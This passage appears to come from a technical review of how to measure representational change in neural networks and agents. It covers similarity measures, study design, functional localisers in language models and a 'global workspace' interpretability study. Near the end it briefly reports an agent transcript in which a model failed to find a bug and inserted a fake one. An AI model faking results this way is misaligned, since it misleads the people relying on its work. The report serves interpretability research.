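Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances. For each recording, the researcher calculates how far apart the activations are for every pair of inputs, and then correlates the two lists of distances:

$$D^X_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad \text{RSA}(X, Y) = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\left(D^X_{ij},\, D^Y_{ij}\right)$$

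Here $x_i$ is the row of $X$ for input $i$. If the agent's responses to apples and pears were nearly identical to each other on day one and still are on day sixty, that pair supports a high score, even if the response to both fruits has changed completely. In this form of RSA, rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly stretching the whole set of points does not change the score. Researchers also use other distances. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses one minus the correlation between two activation patterns.

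Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works in a similar way. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which made it popular for comparing networks, describes the idea as measuring the similarity between every pair of inputs within each representation and then comparing the two sets of similarities. The linear version measures similarity by multiplying two inputs' activations unit by unit and adding up the products. It simplifies to

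$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

CKA scores don't change when a representation is rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly stretched. By design, they do change when some units' activations grow and others' stay the same. As the 2019 paper shows, a measure unaffected by both rotations and the stretching of individual units would also be unaffected by every other invertible linear transformation, including ones that shrink a large difference between inputs almost to nothing.

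RSA and CKA are formally equivalent when RSA includes a step that subtracts the mean, as Alex Williams points out in *Mind over metrics* (The Transmitter). RSA as defined above lacks that step, so the two can give different scores.

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the first table as close as possible to the second, and scores what is left:

$$S_{\text{Procrustes}} = \max_{R^\top R = I} \frac{\langle Y, XR \rangle}{\lVert X \rVert \, \lVert Y \rVert}$$

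This is the direct comparison after the best possible rotation, so rotations and reflections don't affect it. Subtracting the averages removes the effect of shifts, and the division removes the effect of uniform stretching. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the angle whose cosine is this score. To test whether activity has grown overall, a researcher can leave out the division and report the remaining distance.

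Many studies use centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare one network's representations at different times. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) does this over the course of training, and *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* uses CKA to study how networks lose old skills. But each unit in a single network can be matched to itself at a later time, so a rotation of the representation is a real change that could affect later layers. CKA may miss this change because it was designed to compare different networks, whose units don't correspond.

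### Testing an old decoder on new activations

Another approach is to fit a decoder on day one and test it, unchanged, on the activations from day sixty. With $\hat{\beta}_1$ as the coefficients from day one, $h_i^{(2)}$ as the activations for input $i$ on day sixty and $y_i$ as the variable to predict, the score is

$$R^2_{1 \to 2} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(y_i - \hat{\beta}_1^\top h_i^{(2)}\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(y_i - \bar{y}\right)^2}$$

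A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The researcher should subtract the day-one averages from both recordings, because using new averages on day sixty would hide any shift in the activations.

Cross-time decoding needs a comparison with a fresh decoder trained on day sixty. If the old decoder fails and the fresh one succeeds, the information is still there but in a different form. If both fail, the network may have lost the information, or may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The old decoder can't detect any change that leaves its weighted sum the same. In a network with hundreds of units, that includes almost every possible direction of change. The old decoder therefore measures the stability of one variable and provides little information about the rest of the representation.

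### Four inputs worked by hand

Take a network with two units and four reference inputs, A to D, that show food at different places. Food one or two metres to the left has the label 1 or 2, and food one or two metres to the right has the label −1 or −2. On day one the activations are

$$A = (1, 0), \quad B = (2, 0), \quad C = (-1, 0), \quad D = (-2, 0)$$

so a decoder that reads the first coordinate gets every label right.

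By day sixty, all four points have rotated by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, −1) and (0, −2). All six distances between them are unchanged (A and B are still 1 apart, and B and D are still 4 apart), so RSA is exactly 1. CKA is 100 / (10 × 10) = 1, and Procrustes alignment rotates the points back and also gives 1. But the first coordinate is now 0 for every input, so the old decoder always predicts 0 and its $R^2$ falls from 1 to 0. A new decoder that uses the second coordinate would be perfect.

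Now suppose that nothing rotates, but one point moves. B goes from (2, 0) to (2, 3). Its distances to A, C and D grow from 1, 3 and 4 to about 3.16, 4.24 and 5, and the distances among A, C and D stay the same. The correlation between the old and new distances is 0.79. For CKA, after centring, the calculation is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10^2 + 6^2}{10 \times 14.75} = \frac{136}{147.5} \approx 0.92$$

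and for Procrustes alignment it is $\sqrt{136} / \sqrt{10 \times 16.75} \approx 0.90$. The old decoder still reads 2 for B, because the point moved straight up and its first coordinate didn't change.

| Measure | All four inputs rotate by 90° | Only B moves |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Procrustes alignment | 1.00 | 0.90 |
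| Old decoder ($R^2$) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher using only RSA would conclude that the representation changed in the second case but not in the first. A researcher using only the old decoder would conclude the opposite, even though both calculations are correct.

Procrustes alignment gives a higher score than the direct comparison in the second case because it rotates the old line of points by about 31 degrees towards B's new position, which offsets part of B's move. None of the scores shows that the other three inputs did not move at all. When the units correspond, listing how far each input moved (here 0, 3, 0 and 0) is useful before calculating a summary.

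The rotation's effect on behaviour depends on the agent's later layers. If they still read the first coordinate, the agent can no longer tell left from right. If training has rotated their weights to match, the agent behaves as before. The old decoder is like a later layer that didn't adapt, so its failure is a reason to check whether behaviour changed but doesn't show that it did.

### Comparing how activity unfolds

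The measures so far treat a recording as a set of points, but in a recurrent network the order of the points matters too. Dynamical similarity analysis compares the rules by which activity at one step leads to activity at the next. The researcher approximates each recording by a linear rule, $h_{t+1} \approx A h_t$, and measures how far apart the two rules are after the best rotation or reflection $C$:

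$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C^\top C = I} \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^\top \rVert$$

A network's real rule is rarely linear, so researchers usually stack the activations from several recent steps into one long vector and fit a linear rule to these vectors, which gives a better approximation.

Suppose a cue produces the same activity, along a single direction, on day one and day sixty. On day one, half of the activity remains after each time step, and on day sixty, nine tenths remains. After five steps, about 3% of the original activity is left on day one (0.5⁵) and 59% on day sixty (0.9⁵), so the agent now remembers the cue for much longer. Comparing the responses only at the moment of the cue would show no change. Dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity changes from step to step, gives a distance of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

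The method ignores rotations, reflections and uniform stretching, as well as where the activity starts. If the agent began responding to the cue with a different pattern that then faded at the same rate, the fitted rule and the distance would stay the same. The results are harder to interpret for a language model because each step adds a new word. A rule fitted to the model's activations will partly describe the text, so both recordings should use identical text.

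### How much the choice of measure matters

Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) studied comparisons between artificial networks and brains. Their result is now the title of their preprint, *Conclusions drawn from neural network to brain alignment depend strongly on the chosen similarity measure*. Wu and colleagues cite it to support the point that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about which systems are alike.

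The problem also arises with artificial neural networks. Researchers often want to know whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt write in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that widely used measures often disagree even about this. A researcher who follows an agent over time needs the answer because the usual difference between training runs is a natural baseline for judging the size of a change.

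Cloos and colleagues used different similarity measures to compare recurrent networks with recordings from two areas of the monkey brain, made while the animals attended to either the colour or the motion of a display. The ranking of the networks depended on the measure used, as did whether most of the networks did better than simple baselines made by altering the neural data.

One study tested what a high similarity score guarantees by adjusting random noise until it scored close to 1 against real neural data, training decoders on the noise along the way. On one recording, CKA came close to its maximum while the decoder still extracted less about the task than it could from the real data. The score at which the task information appeared also varied between datasets. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 might be good for one monkey dataset, while another needed more than 0.8. Researchers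 therefore can't use published scores to decide how much change counts as large in a different agent.

CKA can be high without the task information because it gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. Suppose an agent's activity has two independent parts, a large one that tracks position and a small one that tracks the goal, and the first has ten times the variance of the second. Experience leaves the position part alone and replaces the goal part with something unrelated. CKA squares the variances, so it falls only to

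$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99$$

whereas the Procrustes score, which doesn't square them, falls to 10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.91. The agent has lost its representation of the goal and CKA has moved by one hundredth. Cloos and colleagues derive this difference in sensitivity mathematically. They also found, on the one dataset they tested, that a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA score but not the reverse.

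Other researchers have checked the measures against something already known to find out which are most reliable. Wu and colleagues used 35 vision networks to test whether each measure rated networks of the same design and training method as more similar than other networks. The gap between the two groups, in standard deviations, was largest for RSA (3.95) and linear CKA (3.91). It was smaller for a looser method that predicts one network's activations as an unrestricted weighted sum of another's. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures with the networks' behaviour. Procrustes distance and linear CKA agreed with behaviour well, and the looser prediction method agreed only moderately.

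These results favour measures of geometry over loose prediction, at least for networks that classify images. But telling families of networks apart is easier than detecting that one agent has learned one new thing. A change in a small part of the activity, like the lost goal above, might greatly affect the agent's behaviour but barely affect a comparison of families.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, found a change that none of the geometric measures detected. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra training objective that pushed the units into clusters. RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores stayed statistically the same, although the two sets of networks differed in how their units were connected and which parts of the input influenced their answers. The researchers add that these measures compare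 what a simple readout could extract and were not designed to show that two networks work by the same mechanism. If an agent's score stays at 1, its mechanism may still have changed, and a researcher would need ablation or steering to find out.

The measures sometimes agree. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), CKA and an older measure that is unaffected by far more kinds of change both grouped recurrent networks by architecture on all three tasks in the study. A finding is more reliable when it holds under such different definitions of similarity.

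Williams recommends reporting several measures, and mentions a review that counted well over 30 in use. With so many available, a researcher could almost always find one that shows a change. It is therefore better to choose the measures in advance, include ones that are insensitive to different kinds of change, and state exactly which version of each the study uses. For changes in an agent over time, a reasonable minimum is one measure of geometry and two decoders for the variable of interest, one trained on the earlier recordings and one on the later recordings.

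### Choosing the reference inputs

All of these scores also depend on which inputs are used. Suppose every reference picture with food is bright and every one without food is dark. An agent that represents food and an agent that represents only brightness would group these pictures the same way, so RSA would give a high score. If experience had changed an agent from representing one to representing the other, the researcher wouldn't notice. As with correlated variables in an encoding model, the researcher can address this by including cases that separate the two, here dark pictures with food and bright pictures without it.

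The test inputs should also include some that are unrelated to the experience. If an agent spends sixty days on one company's software, its representations of questions about that software may change a lot. Questions on other topics, such as cooking or geography, are needed to show whether the change is specific to the software.

Size matters as well. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that standard CKA becomes unreliable when units far outnumber inputs. The reason is easiest to see with random numbers. For two unrelated tables of random activations, linear CKA comes out at roughly

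$$\frac{n}{n + m}$$

With 4,000 units and only 20 inputs, this floor is 4,000 / 4,020, or more than 0.99, so two networks with nothing in common look almost identical. With 40,000 inputs, the floor falls to about 0.09. Corrected versions of CKA exist for small sets of inputs. Researchers can also estimate the floor by shuffling the rows of one table, so that inputs no longer match, and recalculating the score.

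*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image networks was stable with 10,000 pictures, ten from each of a thousand categories. A version of CKA that gives more weight to close neighbours varied more, even with 30,000 pictures, because it depends on fine details of particular pictures. A study of an agent may have only a few hundred reference inputs, so it should calculate CKA on several random subsets of them and report how much the score varies.

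A few unusual inputs can also dominate the comparison. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) moved 2% of the points in a set in random directions and left the rest in place. A good measure should have stayed close to 1, but measures based on nearest neighbours could fail badly. The paper traces these failures to cases where one point with very large activations becomes a close neighbour of almost every other point, which changes the neighbourhoods of points that never moved. The paper's own measures use only the order of the distances, which limits the effect of a small share of outliers. In a study of experience, though, an outlier might be the one input that the agent learned about, so a researcher should examine it before choosing a measure that reduces its influence.

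### Separating the content of experience from its length

If the measures all show that an agent's representations changed between day one and day sixty, the cause may be the content of the agent's work, the amount of work, or something unrelated that happened in the meantime. A design with three groups can separate these possibilities.

All the agents start out identical. One group gets relevant experience, such as fifty repair jobs on a particular software library. Another gets irrelevant experience of equal length, perhaps fifty jobs on spreadsheets, and the last group gets none. The researcher measures every agent's response to the same questions about the library before and after, and calculates the change as one minus the similarity. The figures here are illustrative:

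| Group | Average change |
|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 0.30 |
| Irrelevant experience of equal length | 0.22 |
| No experience | 0.05 |

The agents that did nothing changed by 0.05, which must come from the measurement or from something that affected every group, such as a new date in the instructions. Any experience of this length adds another 0.17 (0.22 − 0.05). Only the remaining 0.08 (0.30 − 0.22) can be attributed to the content of the experience. Without the spreadsheet group, the estimated effect of content would have been 0.25 (0.30 − 0.05), about three times as large. The 0.08 is itself an estimate for these conditions, because the subtraction assumes that the separate effects add up, which may not be exactly true.

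For language-model agents, context length is a serious confound because a model's activations at each word depend on all the preceding text. The attention mechanism divides a fixed total weight among the earlier tokens. If it divided the weight equally, a single instruction token would get 1% in a context of 100 tokens and 0.01% in one of 10,000. Real models divide it unequally, but any added text takes a share, whatever it is about. The position of the reference question in the context also affects the activations. An agent that has just read 50,000 tokens will therefore respond differently from one that has read 50, even if it has learned nothing useful.

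The irrelevant jobs should have a similar layout to the relevant ones and about as many tokens, tool calls, error messages and successes. If the spreadsheet jobs were much easier, the 0.08 could reflect the difference in difficulty instead of knowledge of the library. For agents that learn by changing their weights, the groups also need the same number of training updates, of similar size.

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in neuroscience, between the effects of time and experience. Animals' neural responses to a familiar environment change between visits even when the visits are far apart, but one study found that regular visits made responses in the hippocampus change faster. Time alone does not change an agent with frozen weights, so the group given no experience should hardly change. If that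 group changes noticeably, the researcher should look for a difference in the setup before interpreting the other groups.

Two measurements also can't distinguish a lasting change from a passing fluctuation. Van der Veldt and colleagues reserve the term "representational drift" for changes that build up and don't return to the starting point, and they recommend sampling over long periods and as often as possible. If one agent's change from day one measures 0.10, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.30 on four occasions, and another's measures 0.30, 0.06, 0.28 and 0.07, the first agent's change is building up while the second's is fluctuating, but a single later measurement could give 0.30 for either.

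### Why agents, and not steps, are the sample

Each agent in such a study might produce thousands of steps and hundreds of thousands of tokens, but these are not independent data points, because neighbouring steps in one run share the same history. If an agent misreads its first job, that error can affect everything it does afterwards, so a thousand recordings of the consequences are still evidence of only one misreading.

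The usual formula for the effective number of independent observations is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the total number of recordings, $k$ is the number per agent and $\rho$ is the correlation between recordings from the same agent. Ten agents with 1,000 steps each give 10,000 recordings. With a modest correlation of 0.2, these are worth only about 50 independent ones.

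The simplest solution is to reduce each agent to a single number, its average change, and compare those numbers between groups. Suppose the agents in a group typically differ from one another by 0.10 (their standard deviation). With five agents per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

$$0.10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 0.063$$

so the difference of 0.08 is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. With forty agents per group the standard error falls to about 0.022, and the same 0.08 is much more convincing. Somebody who counted 1,000 steps from each of the five agents as independent, with the same spread, would get a standard error of 0.002 and a wildly overconfident result.

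Runs of an agent are independent when each has its own course of experience, with its own random choices and ideally its own selection of jobs. Replaying one recorded session through forty copies of a model would produce the same activations forty times, apart from rounding differences. Even independent runs of one model count as a single subject for claims about other models, because they share one set of weights.

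### Keeping the test out of the experience

Measuring an animal's response to a familiar place requires putting the animal there again, which gives it another experience of the place. Asking an agent reference questions can also change the agent. The questions enter its context, change its recurrent state, may end up in its notes, and could change its weights if it is still training. An agent that answers questions about a software library every day may learn about the library from the questions.

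With an agent, the researcher can avoid this by pausing it, copying it, testing the copy and then discarding the copy. The original continues unaffected. The copy must include everything that holds the agent's experience, including the weights, the recurrent state or context, and its own duplicate of the notes. The researcher should switch off learning, because even a discarded copy could otherwise change between one reference input and the next. Each input should also get a new copy. If one copy answers them all, the tenth answer depends on the previous nine, and a change in the order of inputs would look like a change in the agent.

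The contents of the copy also determine which change the researcher measures. A copy with the full context reflects everything so far in the session, while one stripped of its context and notes reflects only the weights. The copy also needs its own version of the files and databases the agent can reach, because a test question may prompt it to use a tool. If the copy edited a shared file, it would change what the original observes next.

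## What functional organisation has been found inside language models?

The parts of the brain that process language lie in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists find them with a short test called a functional localiser. A volunteer in a scanner reads ordinary sentences and lists of made-up words, and the researchers select the areas that respond more to the sentences. These areas are called the language network. Damage confined to them can seriously impair a person's language while leaving arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

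### A language network in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the same test on 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, recorded every unit at the output of every layer, and scored each unit by

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_S - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_S$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the unit's average activation magnitudes for sentences and non-words, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. The highest-scoring units make up the model's language network. Llama-3-8B has 131,072 units by this count, so the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

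The researchers then ablated these units in 10 of the models. Without its top 1%, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "fool" over and over, but it still gave the usual ending about the lazy dog when it lost the same number of random units. On three language benchmarks, ablating only 0.125% of units (about 160 in the Llama example) had a large effect, with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference measured in standard deviations) of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units.

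Familiarity is unlikely to fully explain why the selected units respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words, although sentences are far more common in training data. The units also responded more to sentences than to C++ code, which is familiar to many language models. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) addressed the same confound with "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. The neurons that mattered for these sentences overlapped substantially with those that mattered for ordinary English.

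Random units are an imperfect control because they may differ from language units in other ways, such as their layer. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) controlled for layer by choosing as many random neurons as selected neurons in each one. Disabling the 1.1% of neurons most closely tied to grammar changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the random neurons. This comparison doesn't control for the size of the activations, though. If the selected neurons include a few with exceptionally large activations, disabling them could disrupt the model whatever they represent.

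Evidence for other specialised networks is weaker. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialised for reasoning in only three of the 10 models, and units for social inference in four. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ablated units selected for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, in 20 models. These units generally also contributed to pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, so the two abilities appear to share some units.

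### One network or many circuits?

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the circuit behind each of ten tasks in five models. A circuit is the smallest set of components and connections that can do a task when everything else is ablated, and is generally no more than 5% of the model. Five of the tasks depend on the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five need knowledge or reasoning.

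The circuits for form overlapped little with the circuits for knowledge and reasoning, as expected if models have a separate language network. But the form circuits also overlapped little with one another. A second measure, how well one task's circuit performs another task, supported the division more strongly, because circuits did better on other tasks of the same kind.

These findings may be compatible with a general language network, because a model could have both general language units and separate circuits for particular tasks. To find a circuit for agreement, researchers compare an input such as "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet" and look for connections that matter to the difference. This comparison excludes any component that processes both phrases identically, although a localiser that contrasts sentences with non-words would detect it. Closely related tasks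 seem to share components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title with a localiser that contrasts grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

### Grouping features into parcels

A localiser can only find functions that a researcher thought to test for. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) first group a model's internal features and then work out what each group does. They call the groups parcels, after the areas into which neuroscientists divide the cortex.

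A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. To separate these, Sun and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature. For Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, there are 16,384 features in each of 26 layers. The researchers recorded them on answers from many benchmark datasets, discarded those that were rarely active or unselective, and clustered the rest. The cost of assigning feature $j$ to parcel $p$ is

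$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01 \sum_{\ell} r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell - \ell_j|$$

where $z_j$ describes which sentences activate the feature, $\mu_p$ is the parcel's average profile, $\ell_j$ is the feature's layer and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel's features in layer $\ell$. The first part groups features that respond to the same sentences, and the last part mildly discourages parcels spread over distant layers.

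They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which had the best combined score for clustering quality and a language model's ratings of the parcel descriptions. A different combined score might have led to another number, so the model doesn't necessarily have 270 natural parts. A language model also wrote the descriptions, and three people checked a sample of 60.

Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. But the researchers had also used the effects of suppression to define those links, so this check is not fully independent. In another test, they strengthened some parcels and weakened others to make Gemma2-2B refuse harmful requests more often. Refusals on one benchmark rose from 38.3% to 98.6%, but that figure doesn't show whether the model still answered harmless requests.

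Sun and colleagues compared the parcels with human brains using fMRI data from eight people who listened to stories. They predicted the response of each cortical area from the model's parcel activations for the same words, and tested the predictions on a story not used in the fitting. The average correlation across ten language-related areas was 0.407, compared with 0.367 for the model's ordinary activations and 0.123 for word rate. Squaring the first two figures gives roughly 17% and 13% of the variance.

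The functional grouping may explain the gain, but a regression with 270 predictors is also less prone to overfitting than one with 2,304 ordinary activations. Randomly grouping the features into 270 sets would help separate these explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include this control. The significance test treated cortical areas as the sample, so it doesn't show how well the result would generalise to other people.

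### From parcels to models of human choice

Sun and colleagues next had Gemma2-2B read records of five psychology experiments and assign a probability to each of the volunteers' choices. They used these probabilities to calculate how well the model fitted each person, then used regression to predict that fit from the parcel activations. For people left out of the regression, the correlation between predicted and actual fit ranged from 0.213 in a gambling task to 0.598 in a memory task. The parcel activations therefore help predict which people the model imitates well, but part of this correlation could come from something simple, such as how repetitive a person's choices were, because the model reads those choices.

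They also used the parcels to propose new cognitive models of the two-step task. In this task, a person makes a first choice that leads, with odds of 70 to 30, to one of two second choices, which may bring a reward. People can plan with these odds in mind or repeat what paid off before. The standard model combines the two with a fixed weight $\tau$:

$$Q^{\text{net}} = \tau Q^{\text{planned}} + (1-\tau)\,Q^{\text{habit}}$$

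The researchers selected people whose choices Gemma2-2B fitted better than the standard model did. An agent built on GPT-5.2 received summaries of the parcels involved and proposed mechanisms that the standard model lacked, such as a weight that changes with the person's uncertainty about the odds. A second agent turned the proposals into code. As a control, the same agents produced another model from the behaviour alone.

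The table compares the three models by the Akaike information criterion, $\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the probability of the observed choices under the model. Lower values are better.

| Model | Parameters | AIC, first dataset | AIC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Proposed from behaviour alone | 18 | 268.73 | 473.53 |
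| Proposed from behaviour and parcels | 24 | 262.45 | 465.95 |

The model proposed with the parcels did best, but it has almost five times as many parameters as the standard one. The researchers tested it on new people, but they refitted it to each person and scored it on the same choices they used for fitting, so only the penalty $2k$ guards against overfitting. A common correction for small samples adds $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$, where $n$ is the number of observations. If each trial counts as one observation, the lead over the standard model shrinks from 6.3 to about 1.2 on the first dataset (about 250 trials per person) and from 12.3 to 9.3 on the second (about 400). The parcels look useful as a source of hypotheses about people, which is how Sun and colleagues present them.

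### The global workspace

Global workspace theory describes how the whole brain is organised. It holds that many specialised processors work in parallel, outside awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processors can read. The workspace can hold only a little at a time, so contents compete for entry. In the neuronal version of the theory, the brain suddenly amplifies the winning content, which is called ignition.

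Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude models in July 2026. They started by looking for representations that a model could put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activations at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

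$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns the final layer's activations into words gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Activity along a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token at some point. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. They use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

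This definition partly guarantees a link between the J-space and the model's output, but not that the model reasons with the same representations, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, without mentioning a spider. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts.

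The researchers also built vectors for the hidden concepts by a different method and split each into a part inside the J-space, which had only 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when they kept the swapped concept out of the J-space.

Another experiment used one Spanish passage for several tasks. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for "French" made the model call the passage French and name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was similar across eight passages. All of these tasks depend on the passage's language, but the model apparently uses the J-space only when it has to report the language or reason from it.

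Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the ten most active J-space directions at each position. The strongest version of this ablation barely affected sentiment classification but reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning to nearly zero. On its own, this result is weaker evidence than the passage experiment, because any damage to the model may impair harder tasks more.

### Structural signatures of a workspace

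Gurnee and colleagues also tested three of the theory's claims about structure. One is that a workspace should occupy only part of the system, and most of the J-space's abstract content appeared between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. They also looked for something like ignition by blending two country names in varying proportions and recording the response. In early layers the activations shifted smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% depth they switched abruptly from one country to the other. One version of this measurement didn't use the Jacobian lens, so the lens can't have created the effect.

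The second prediction is limited capacity. About 25 directions were active at a time, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variance. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were detectable in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at a single layer.

The third is broadcast. Later components amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. When the researchers ablated the 1% of attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that relayed these directions best, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Ablating random heads in the same layers caused no drop.

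These similarities have limits. The brain's workspace relies on recurrent loops, but a language model computes each token in a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues offer no evidence of separate, specialised processors around the J-space, and they do not settle whether the abrupt switch corresponds to ignition.

They also tested whether training can change what enters the J-space. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and concepts such as "honest" appeared in the J-space. Ablating those representations largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that the training changed behaviour by changing the model's representations.

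### What the workspace result leaves open about consciousness

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues study only the functions associated with access and take no position on experience. Concluding that Claude has experiences would require two assumptions that the experiments don't test: that the theory is right about people, and that these functions are sufficient for experience without the brain's recurrent loops or biology.

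In one experiment, ablating part of the J-space made models describe their own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. It also flattened their descriptions of other people's experiences. The ablation seems to have affected how the models write about experience in general, so the result provides little evidence that they have experiences themselves.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory, discuss the question in an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic before the study was finished, and some of their questions led to changes in it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method with a small reproduction on an open model, concludes that the result neither demonstrates subjective experience nor rules it out.

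### Does similarity to brain data show a shared mechanism?

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that small sets of language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did. The model and the person receive the same words and may track the same properties of those words by different means, so this result and the results with parcels do not establish that models process language as people do.

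Suppose that a brain area's response is $y = s + u$ and a unit's activation is $h = s + v$, where $s$ is a property of the text and $u$ and $v$ are unrelated to it and to each other. If all three have a variance of 1, $y$ and $h$ correlate at 0.5, no matter how differently the brain and the model calculate $s$. Toneva's finding about word length, described earlier, is a real example of a misleading match caused by a shared property.

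The best reply is that some of the shared properties are more complex. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) links the match to areas that respond consistently to a concept in different forms, such as text and pictures. Word length could hardly explain this. The language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues identified also responded to scrambled and Jabberwocky sentences in a pattern similar to the brain's. Two systems that must extract the same structure from language might even arrive at the same method, and the shared statistics would then help explain the shared mechanism.

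Language models and the brain may share a mechanism, but the data mainly support the claim that they share information. A stronger test would be to disable a model circuit thought to work like a part of the brain. If it does work that way, the model should make the kinds of errors that patients with damage to that part make, including on sentences designed to distinguish between competing explanations.

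### From single inputs to agents

Nearly all of these results come from models that processed single inputs. The localisers used isolated sentences, and NeuroCogMap used question–answer pairs of at most 1,024 tokens. Even in the two-step task, Gemma2-2B only assigned probabilities to choices that people had already made.

Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to a few agent transcripts. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The word "panic" appeared in the lens when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception. These are selected cases, and they don't show how an agent's internal organisation changes as it works. An agent may depend less on an internal workspace than a model that answers at once. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its steps on maths problems, ablating the J-space did much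 less damage, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

A localiser needs only a few hundred short inputs, so researchers could rerun it as an agent gains experience, either with the agent's context included in the input or after further training.

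## How do representations form while an agent learns by reinforcement?

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with random weights, and researchers can save a checkpoint every few thousand updates during training. They can then repeat the same recordings at each checkpoint to see when information about places, goals or rules first becomes decodable, and whether behaviour changes at the same time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did this with the foraging agents mentioned earlier, in a simulated landscape called ForageWorld.

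### The foraging task

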